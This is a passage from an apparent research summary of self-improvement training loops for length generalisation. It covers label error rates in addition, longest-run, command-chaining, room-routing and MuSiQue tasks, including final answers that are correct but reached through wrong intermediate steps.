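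A filter that rejects sums with such carries kept the labels at least 97.6% accurate in every round. After the last round, the model trained with the filter solved 93.7% of sums with 8 to 23 digits, while the model trained without it solved 33.5%. The filter works well because the researchers know exactly when the rule fails, but a loop that checks answers against a key has no equally simple test for flawed reasoning.

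The total error rate can stay the same while the source of the errors changes. In the second task, finding the longest run of identical symbols in a string, about 6% of the unfiltered labels were wrong in both the first and last rounds. In the first round, the rule accounted for essentially all of these errors. By the last round, it accounted for errors on only 3.1% of the problems, so the model's wrong answers to the parts must have accounted for at least another 2.9%.

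#### Errors from the model

Wrong answers to the parts also reduced accuracy when the rule was sound. For chains of text-processing commands, each label joined commands that the model had written separately. In later rounds, the first part was a chain of several commands written by the current model, and Shin and colleagues identify this part as the least reliable.

Reusing the model's longer outputs, and not length alone, seems to have introduced many of the errors behind the fall from 91.2% to 69.7%. When Shin and colleagues had the initial model write every command separately, the joined commands solved 92.9% of six-command test problems. The comparison is only approximate because the test problems differ from the training problems. Even so, the trained model's accuracy on six-command problems rose by 21.4 points between the first and third rounds.

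Early mistakes matter more when the starting model is weak. In the task with connected rooms, a starting model that found a correct route through 99.4% of single rooms produced wrong labels for 4.7% of 13-room problems, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms produced wrong labels for 77.1%. If the weaker model had kept its initial error rate of about 21% per room, with independent errors, about 96% of its labels would have been wrong. The actual share may have been lower because the model became better at individual rooms or because its mistakes tended to occur together.

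#### Labels from the model's direct answers

Shin and colleagues also tested loops that label each long problem with the model's direct answer. Lee and colleagues (2025) had used this approach to extend addition to much longer numbers, adding one digit per round and discarding answers that were noticeably too short. They also found that wrong labels can carry errors into later rounds.

In the rerun by Shin and colleagues, the model could initially add numbers of up to eight digits accurately, and it learned nine-digit sums in the first round. After 16 rounds, it still could not add longer numbers. Most of its labels for ten-digit sums were wrong, and a length filter cannot detect a wrong sum with the right number of digits. Lee and colleagues had reported success with the approach, but Shin and colleagues conclude that it depends on how far a model's ability already extends beyond its training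 range, which is hard to know in advance.

#### Right answers with wrong steps

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts from a collection of passages, label accuracy rose over the rounds. The model answered simpler questions in sequence and used each answer in the next question. The three rounds used questions with two, three and four steps.

| Model | Right labels, rounds 1 to 3 | Right labels with a wrong step, rounds 1 to 3 |
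|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44.8%, 42.3%, 49.9% | 6.8%, 15.9%, 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5%, 63.1%, 65.6% | 8.2%, 19.6%, 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2%, 66.5%, 70.5% | 8.9%, 18.6%, 36.8% |

For the two larger models, accuracy increased every time. The longer questions were only a little harder for the starting models. The 9-billion-parameter model, for example, had answered 43% of two-step test questions and 38% of four-step ones directly. Each model's improvement therefore outweighed the extra difficulty.

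The first two columns are percentages of all labels. Among only the labels with correct final answers, all of which would pass a check against an answer key, the share with at least one wrong step rose from about 14% to 52% for the largest model.

That increase overstates how much the reasoning deteriorated. A four-step question has more steps that can go wrong than a two-step one, and the audit of individual steps counted some acceptable alternative answers as errors. The wrong steps also never entered the training text, because the model learned to give only the final answer, whereas in expert iteration it would have learned to write the steps too.
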